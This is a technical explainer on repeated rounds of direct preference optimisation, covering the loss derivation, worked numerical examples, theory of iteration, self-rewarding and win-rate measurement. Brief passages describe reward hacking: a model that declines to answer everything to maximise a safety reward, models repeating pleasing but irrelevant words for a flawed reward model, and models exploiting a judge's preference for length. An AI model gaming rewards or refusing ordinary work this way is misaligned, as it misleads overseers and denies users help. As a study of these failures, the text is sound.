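# Whether repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation keep improving generated text

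## What does another round of direct preference optimisation do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two outputs, marked to show which one people (or software standing in for people) preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method behind assistants such as ChatGPT.

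Basic DPO trains a model once on a fixed set of preference pairs. In iterative DPO, the newly trained model generates new outputs, a person or an automated system compares them, and the model trains again on the result. Whether the text keeps improving over repeated rounds depends a good deal on details of this loop that differ between papers.

### Examples, comparisons and a penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After the initial training on a large amount of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, with hired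 labellers writing demonstrations.

SFT gives a model only outputs to imitate, so bad outputs can become more likely along with good ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters on correct solutions to school maths problems. The probability of its incorrect solutions also rose, staying close to that of the correct ones. A preference pair adds an output to move away from. Pairs also often take less work to collect, since most people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write a good one.

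To train on such choices one needs a mathematical model of them, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

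In the Bradley-Terry model, two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 62%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same number to the scores of all outputs for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this. Because the model gives each output a single score, it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

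RLHF uses this in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs as people would, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Pushing without restraint goes badly. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a model that maximises a reward for safety and ends up declining to answer anything; other models learn to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because a flawed reward model scores them highly. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

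$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The formula averages, over outputs generated by $\pi$, the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The result is zero when the two models give every output the same probability.

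### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as RLHF, high reward minus the penalty, with a setting called beta ($\beta$) that fixes the price of moving:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now fold the reference and the reward into a single distribution:

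$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's odds against a rival by $e$, about 2.7.

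As a recipe this is useless on its own, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly produce. The trick is to read the equation in the other direction. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any model, paired with a reference, thus defines a reward. The first term is the implicit reward: beta times the log-ratio, the logarithm of how much more or less probable the output has become. The second term is the intractable one, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Substitute, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from four probabilities, with $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

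$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. DPO in this form needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty is still implicit in the loss, through the reference model in the denominators. The idealised derivation assumes that $\pi$ can take any form and that preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, while a real network is trained on a finite number of pairs and has to extrapolate to everything else.

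### One pair, worked through

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO code. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin between the implicit rewards are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$.

Suppose that after some training the chosen output has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −3. The chosen output is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The odds of the chosen output over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 148, but the loss has fallen only modestly, and the probability of the recorded preference implied by the rewards is still only 62%.

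Rafailov and colleagues used a larger beta, 0.5, for summarising Reddit posts. At that setting, the same two log-ratios give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079. Because the loss is already low, further training on the pair moves the model little, which is how a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair, the weight drops from 0.05 at the start to about 0.038. It would be larger than 0.05 if the implicit reward were higher for the rejected output. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

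The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 give the same 0.474 as +2 and −3, even though −1 means the chosen output has become less probable. Pang and colleagues found that the probability of chosen solutions fell during standard DPO, and they added an SFT-style term on the chosen output to stop it.

When a second round starts with the new model as the reference, both log-ratios return to 0 by definition and the loss returns to 0.693, although the model is no worse than before. If the same pair came up again and training again reached +2 and −3, the loss curve would look just like the first one, but the model would be at +4 and −6 relative to where it began. Keeping the original reference would avoid the reset, and this pair would begin the second round at a loss of 0.474, but the second round trains on different pairs. With either reference, comparing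 training losses across rounds does not show whether the text has improved.

### Why anyone repeats it

DPO assumes that the outputs in its pairs come from the reference model. Training changes what the model generates, and the fixed pairs contain no comparisons of the new text. The purpose of another round is to get on-policy data, which means outputs from the model being trained.

Repeated rounds of preference training predate DPO. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the idea to work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 noted that collecting comparisons and training on them "can be iterated continuously", though most of its own comparisons came from supervised models. A month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers reported that their reward models became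 less trustworthy at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of data at those scores. Their remedy, "iterated online RLHF", was to use the best current model to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers, mix these with the old ones, train a new reward model and a new assistant, and repeat the process.

Two training runs tested whether the improvement came only from having more data. Both used the same settings and equal amounts of data, but one had about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection, while the other had about 15,000 from each of three sources, including the iterated models. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the mixed data, so quantity alone was not the explanation. The test covered only helpfulness, and it used RLHF rather than direct preference optimisation.

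The original paper introduced DPO in May 2023 as a procedure to be run once. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF). One open question in the paper was whether a DPO model could label its own outputs to make use of prompts without human labels.

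Iterative versions followed in December 2023. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) built one in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, largely as a fair comparison for the rival loss function that was the paper's main subject. Xiong and colleagues arrived at iterative DPO from theory the same month. In May 2024, *RLHF Workflow* (2024) still described the online iterative form of DPO as "largely under-explored" and offered open-source developers a guide to reproducing it. Two months later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported six rounds of post-training at Meta, each with SFT followed by DPO.

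### The loop as an algorithm

Stripped of variations, the procedure starts from an SFT model, a set of prompts and some source of labels. Many versions first run ordinary DPO on an existing set of pairs. Each round then goes like this:

1. **Sample.** For each prompt, the current model generates several outputs. Xu and colleagues used four; Pang and colleagues used 30.
2. **Label.** A person, a model or an automatic check scores or compares the outputs.
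3. **Pair.** The best output becomes the chosen one and the worst the rejected one. Prompts whose outputs all tie usually drop out.
4. **Train.** The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. **Replace.** The trained model takes over as the generator for the next round and, in many versions, as the reference model too.

Researchers usually pair the best output with the worst, but this isn't required. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated eight outputs per prompt and sent the two with the closest implicit rewards for labelling. With the same number of labels, this worked better than choosing a random pair, while choosing the two furthest apart worked worse.

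Preference data can be more or less on-policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes the iterative setting, where a very large batch of pairs is collected before each update, from a fully online one that updates after every pair. In a round of iterative DPO, the outputs come from the current model at the first training step, but the model has changed somewhat by the last. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) nevertheless classes iterative DPO as an on-policy method, while the Llama 3 paper reserves that label for algorithms like PPO. Meta's pairs were even less on-policy, since the two outputs for each prompt came from two different models.

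### Choices that separate the versions

Methods called iterative DPO can differ in nearly every step. The most visible difference is how they label preferences. Meta paid people to choose between outputs and rate how strong each preference was, then left pairs rated too close out of the training set. Xu and colleagues used a reward model. Pang and colleagues needed neither because their maths problems came with answers, so correct solutions could be used as chosen outputs and incorrect ones as rejected outputs.

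The model can also grade itself. In the self-rewarding method (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model generates several outputs and then scores them when prompted to act as a judge. The highest- and lowest-scoring outputs form the pair. The model can also label its outputs using the implicit reward, which DPO provides without extra training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the implicit reward lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and outputs, which each new round produces. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of iterative DPO's advantage over one-off DPO to the separate reward model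 and part to the fresh outputs.

Rounds of DPO can also differ in what they carry over from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the options for RLHF, most of which apply unchanged to DPO. Training can start from the last round's model, the SFT model, or a blend of the two. It can use only the latest pairs, all pairs so far, or a sample from every round. Both choices affect how far early mistakes persist.

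| Version | Who labels | Where each round starts | Pairs used for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Reward model | SFT model | Old and new |
| Pang and colleagues | Known answers | Last round's model | New only |
| Yang and colleagues | Reward model in place of people | Last round's model | New only |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | People | A newly trained SFT model | Mainly the latest batches |

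The starting model and the reference model are separate choices. Yang and colleagues start each round from the last round's model but always use the original SFT model as the reference. Pang and colleagues use the last round's model as both, so the penalty for moving away from the reference covers only the current round's changes rather than all changes since SFT. Xiong and colleagues, who keep the initial model as the reference, argue that updating it each round resembles methods that maximise reward with no penalty.

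Studies also differ in whether each round uses new prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe splitting the prompts so that each round gets its own share, whereas Pang and colleagues reuse the same set of about 7,500 problems in every round.

### Rounds are not epochs

An epoch is one pass over a fixed set of data. Three epochs of DPO train the model on the same pairs three times, and by the third pass the outputs in those pairs may look little like what the model now generates. Each round uses a new set of outputs and labels, and may train on them for one or more epochs.

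Extra epochs can reduce accuracy, though the effect depends on the other settings. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO for one, two and three epochs and measured how often its implicit reward agreed with held-out preferences. At a beta of 0.1 and the higher of two learning rates, agreement fell from 80.0% to 79.9% to 78.7%. At the lower learning rate, it rose from 79.1% to 80.4%. They chose two epochs for the initial DPO training, which they completed before starting their two rounds.

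Papers also differ in what they count as a round. Xu and colleagues report two "iterations", but the first is ordinary DPO on existing human comparisons, so only the second uses newly generated outputs. All four of Pang and colleagues' iterations use new outputs. Llama 3 went through six rounds, but Meta also collected new human preferences and new SFT data in each round, trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, and made the prompts harder as the model improved. Because so much else changed, Llama 3's results are not evidence that six rounds of DPO alone would help.

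## What does theory predict for repeated rounds?

The exact solution behind the DPO loss also shows what further rounds would do if each one reached its optimum. Take a starting model $\pi_0$, and let every round use the same reward $r$, the same beta and the last round's model as the reference. The first round reweights the starting model by reward, and the second reweights the result in the same way:

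$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Running $T$ rounds gives the same solution as running one round with beta divided by $T$, so ten rounds at a beta of 1 end at the same model as one round at 0.1. The extra rounds move the model further from its start but add no information about which outputs are good, because the judge's scores don't change between rounds.

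Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, study the same recursion for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They identify it as mirror descent, an optimisation method that penalises each step for moving away from the previous step's result. Because each step only multiplies existing probabilities, an output that starts with zero probability can never gain any. Language models give nearly every text some probability, but for most texts it is so small that sampling will never produce them.

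### Three texts and an unreliable judge

Suppose beta is 1 and a model can produce only three texts, A, B and C, for some prompt, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A judge scores them 0, 1 and 2. One exact round multiplies the probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

Now let the true qualities be 0, 1 and 0.3. The judge is right about A and B but badly overrates C.

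| Round | A | B | C | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.39 |

The judge's average score rises by 0.56, then 0.52, then 0.26. These gains would shrink even if the judge were perfect, since no text scores above 2. The average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores among the model's current outputs, divided by beta. By round 3, 86% of the outputs are text C, so little variance remains.

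Gains can grow for several rounds before they shrink, though. If a model can produce only two texts, scored 0 and 1, and starts with a 1% chance of producing the better one, its average score starts at 0.01 and rises over six rounds to 0.03, 0.07, 0.17, 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80. The gains grow through the fifth round and begin to fall in the sixth.

In the three-text case, true quality rises while probability moves away from A, then falls as C replaces B. With unlimited rounds, the model would produce only C, at a quality of 0.3, which is lower than at the start. The judge's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when true quality begins to fall. This is a small example of overoptimisation, which researchers have measured in real models.

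### When new outputs get new labels

The picture changes if the judge does. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, train image-and-text models in three stages, each with its own preference pairs. If $r_t$ is the reward at stage $t$, the rewards simply add up:

$$\pi_T \propto \pi_0\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)$$

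Suppose developers notice the problem with text C after round one and correct its score to 0.3. True quality over the three rounds is then 0.48, 0.66 and 0.81, instead of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.39. If the score had been correct from the start, true quality would have reached 0.89. The final value is lower than that because the first round's mistake is still in the sum, although later rounds outweigh it.

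Random labelling errors do less harm over repeated rounds than systematic ones. If each round's errors are independent of the last round's, $T$ rounds multiply the real difference in quality by $T$ but the typical accumulated error by only $\sqrt{T}$. Nine rounds would therefore make the real difference three times as large relative to the error. An error that recurs in every round grows as fast as the real difference, so repetition doesn't reduce its relative size. Scoring new outputs with an unchanged reward model risks recurring errors, because developers get scores for more texts but nobody corrects the scores.

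Theory gives a rough prediction of how much fresh human labels help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers RLHF that moves a fixed total distance from the starting model in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model trained for each round. Compared with a single round, the true score rises by an amount proportional to $\log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. This assumes that each new reward model is as easy to over-optimise as the last, and the paper expects the formula to fail once the rounds become very short.

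### Why fresh outputs help even with the same judge

More rounds are equivalent to a smaller beta only under exact optimisation, which in effect requires the score of every possible output. A real round uses only a handful of outputs per prompt, and a text that isn't among them can't appear in a preference pair. If the starting model generates four outputs, text C is absent 66% of the time. That would fall to 19% after one exact round and about 1% after two.

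Shu and colleagues quantify this for a related method, which fits the model to a stored batch of weighted outputs. If the batch covers a fraction $s$ of the ideal model's probability, the best model confined to those outputs falls short by $\beta\log(1/s)$, measured in reward minus penalty. For a first-round batch without text C, $s$ is 0.66, so the best such model falls 0.42 short of the attainable 0.77. Closing this gap requires new samples, because more epochs on the same batch cannot do it.

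Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a convergence result for DPO itself. In their version, each round draws pairs from the current model and labels them with the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, but the reference is always the original model, so every round has the same target, $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the batches are large enough, a bound on the distance to this target shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the number of pairs in each batch. As the model improves, it produces more informative pairs for training the next one.

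The baseline is an offline learner, which gets all its pairs from the starting model. Let $C$ measure how poorly that model's outputs cover the target model's, let $R$ bound the distance between the two models, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error. In the worst case, the offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. Repeated sampling needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then ignoring constants, the offline learner needs a million pairs and repeated sampling needs about 39,000. The proof assumes that labels have no systematic error and that the models belong to a simplified family, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features apart from normalisation.

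Researchers disagree about whether the reference should move. Kim and colleagues argue against moving it because the cumulative formula eventually puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, even when the reward is correct and people would have liked some variety. Li and colleagues favour moving it because a distant reference can hold back learning in later stages, and resetting it returns the penalty to zero. In the three-text example, a fixed reference would keep the model at the first-round probabilities, with a true quality of 0.48, however many rounds followed. That would be a good place to stop with this judge, but with an accurate judge the model would miss most of the available improvement.

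Kim and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares outputs with those of GPT-4 Turbo. DPO with a fixed reference raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer outputs, from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. REBEL, a related method that moves the reference, peaked at 43.8% in round three and slipped to 42.9% by round five. This fits the theory, but the drop is under one point, and the DPO run stopped at round three, too early to show a similar decline. A modified REBEL that subtracts part of the reward the model has already absorbed offers a closer comparison. It was still improving in round five, when it reached 44.1%.

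*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests the equivalence more directly by comparing RLHF runs that reset the reference at each iteration with runs that keep the original reference and divide beta by the iteration number. Exact optimisation would give the same model either way. In practice, the shrinking beta beat a constant one, but resetting the reference beat both. According to the paper, a reset keeps the model near outputs on which the reward model had worked well in the previous iteration, while a weaker penalty centred on the original model doesn't.

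### When the model is its own judge

All of this assumes a judge outside the model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop without one, in which the reward for an output is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t = \log\pi_t$. In each round the model generates pairs of outputs, and a DPO-style loss trains it until the gap between their implicit rewards matches the gap between their log-probabilities. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

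$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,\exp\left(\frac{\log\pi_t}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each exact update raises every probability to the same power and renormalises. At a beta of 1 the power is 2, and the probability of text A rises from 0.6 to 0.78, 0.94 and 0.996 over three rounds. The powers compound because the reward sharpens along with the model, so the exponent after $T$ rounds is $(1+1/\beta)^T$. At a beta of 0.1 it is 11 after one round and 121 after two.

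The objective in Fu and colleagues' paper multiplies the penalty by $1/\beta$ instead of the usual $\beta$, which would make the exponent $1+\beta$. Their loss function and proofs follow the usual convention, as do the formulas here.

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. The model's favourite output at the start is its favourite after every exact round, and the only thing that changes is how strongly the model favours it. Fu and colleagues track this with the policy condition number, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely output $y_t^*$:

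$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

For the three texts, this number starts at 1.67 and falls to 1.28, 1.06 and then 1.00. It can be much larger for realistic text. If every token in the most likely output has a probability of at most 0.9, it is at least about 38,000 for an output of 100 tokens and more than $10^{22}$ for one of 500.

A large condition number makes a single round unreliable. Fu and colleagues count the round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite output a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems they can construct, and leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the failure rate of any such algorithm is at least

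$$\left(\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. The threshold of one half matters because below it, picking the likeliest token at each step can miss the likeliest output. Suppose the first token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with 0.4, and "yes" splits evenly between two endings while "no" has only one. Picking token by token leads to an output with probability 0.3, though one with 0.4 was available.

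The main theorem gives an upper bound after $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad a = c^{-1/2}, \qquad b_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{(1-T)/2}$$

The term $b_T$ shrinks as rounds are added, but $a$ remains. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response to any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. If $c$ and $\gamma$ stay fixed, using four times as many samples per round halves the bound. The starting model affects the bound through $\kappa_0$, which appears in $b_T$, and this term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples and a $c$ of 0.01, each further round divides it by about 3.3.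 Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, and that this is why self-rewarding works.

### What the theorem guarantees

The bound doesn't show that several rounds succeed where one would fail. The minimum that defines $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the term that fades over the rounds is never larger than the permanent one. Even infinitely many rounds would therefore at most halve the bound. In the numerical example, the permanent term is 10 and the fading term starts at 10 or less. The paper's formula for how many rounds it takes to suppress the starting model's influence has $\log(c\,\kappa_0)$ in its numerator, which is never positive. Extra rounds can also lower $c$ and make the bound worse. The theorem does show that the process can stay under control if $c$ and $\gamma$ don't become too small.

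The theorem also requires beta to be at most roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples, that limit is about 0.01, and a single exact update at that value would raise probabilities to the power of 101. One round would then put nearly all the probability on the most likely response, unless the second most likely was very close.

The bound's most important limit is that it does not include quality. With the qualities used earlier, 0, 1 and 0.3, text A is the model's most likely output and also its worst. Three rounds of self-reward at a beta of 1 lower the average quality from 0.33 to 0.20, then 0.06, then 0.004. If the same texts instead have qualities of 1, 0.3 and 0, the average rises from 0.69 to 0.84, then 0.96, then 1.00. The probabilities, condition numbers and error bounds are identical in the two cases. Fu and colleagues accept that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external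 true preference".

They also point out that experiments with self-rewarding models show fast early gains and then a plateau, which is the pattern exponential decay would produce. But Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method prompts the model to grade its own outputs, and the output with the best grade need not be the most probable one. Repeating this could change which outputs are more probable than others, for better or worse, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

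### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that self-training cannot create information the model lacks, but can make existing information easier to reach. Computing the probability of a given text is easy, whereas finding the most probable of all possible texts can be extremely hard. If the most probable texts also tend to be the best, a model may rarely produce good answers even though it assigns them a higher probability than other texts. Training can then move more probability towards those answers, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. They had already derived the power $1+1/\beta$ for a single round, along with a lower bound governed by the same quantity as Fu and colleagues' condition number. Algorithms that deliberately explore unlikely outputs can escape that bound in some cases.

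Huang and colleagues tested whether probability tracks quality on maths, logic and science questions. They sampled up to 50 answers per question and kept the most probable. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. It did not always beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the method selected short answers that skipped the reasoning. Raw log-probability tends to be higher for short answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

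Training on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition maths and by 2% on school maths. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of a single round of supervised training. They are reasonable evidence that sharpening can work once, on questions with one right answer. They are much weaker evidence about clinical letters, where many different texts are acceptable and there is no particular reason to expect the most probable one to be correct.

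He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what happens when sharpening continues in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, though they used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In one of their set-ups, the reward is 1 for whichever answer the model gives most often and 0 for the rest. They prove that, if the most common answer stays the same during training, the model converges on it, whether or not it is correct. When they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems this way, its accuracy at first kept pace with that of a model trained on the true answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps.

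He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, this time rewarding confidence. In 22 cases training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured. In two others the favoured answer changed from wrong to right, and in one it changed from right to wrong.

One of their results doesn't fit the formula, which treats each prompt separately. They chose six problems on which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong and trained the model on each one separately, starting afresh each time. Its answers to two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right. All prompts share the same network, so sharpening one answer can change the ranking of answers to another question. The exact solution doesn't predict when that will help.

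## How is improvement measured from one round to the next?

Researchers need a measurement from outside the training loop to tell whether a round improved the text, because neither the training loss nor the score that training maximises can show this. They usually have the model from each round answer the same test prompts, then compare its answers with another model's answers, a reference text or the facts of a case.

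### Win rate against a fixed opponent

For general writing, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval 2.0 calculates it. The benchmark has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

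Because the opponent never changes, results can be compared across rounds, but equal improvements do not raise the win rate by equal amounts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 55% would raise a 95% win rate to only 95.9%. A model that improves at a steady pace will therefore seem to slow down once it wins nearly every comparison.

The choice of opponent also affects the result. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models by win rate, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used.

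### Win rate against the previous round

Comparing each round with the one before directly tests for small changes, but a series of wins does not show the total gain. The margins over 50% cannot be added, because three successive win rates of 70% would then give a win rate of 110% against the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add up, so three successive win rates of 70% would imply a win rate of 93% against the starting model.

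Real results need not follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose the test prompts fall into three equal groups, and a judge ranks the answers of the starting model and two later rounds like this:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Round 2 | Round 1 | Start |
| Second third | Round 1 | Start | Round 2 |
| Last third | Start | Round 2 | Round 1 |

Round 1 beats the starting model on two thirds of the prompts, and round 2 beats round 1 on two thirds. But round 2 loses to the starting model on two thirds. This happens because each round gained on some prompts and lost on others, not because the judge made a mistake.

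Judge models also contradict themselves. In the study by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar, as successive rounds usually are. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on more than 20% in both cases, so newer judges may well do better than either. Averaged over all prompts, there was no case where one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%.

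The simplest remedy is to compare each round's model directly with the starting model. A more thorough one is to compare every version with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. For five rounds and a starting model, this takes 15 pairings.

### Adjusting for length

Many judges prefer longer answers, and a model can exploit this without getting any better. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons in the first case and 64.3% in the second. To correct for this, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

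$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + c\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The weights $\phi$ and $c$ come from the fit. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long. For example, suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.3, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The raw chance of winning is then 58%, and the length-controlled chance is 43%.

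With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a much smaller gap. Across models, the scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

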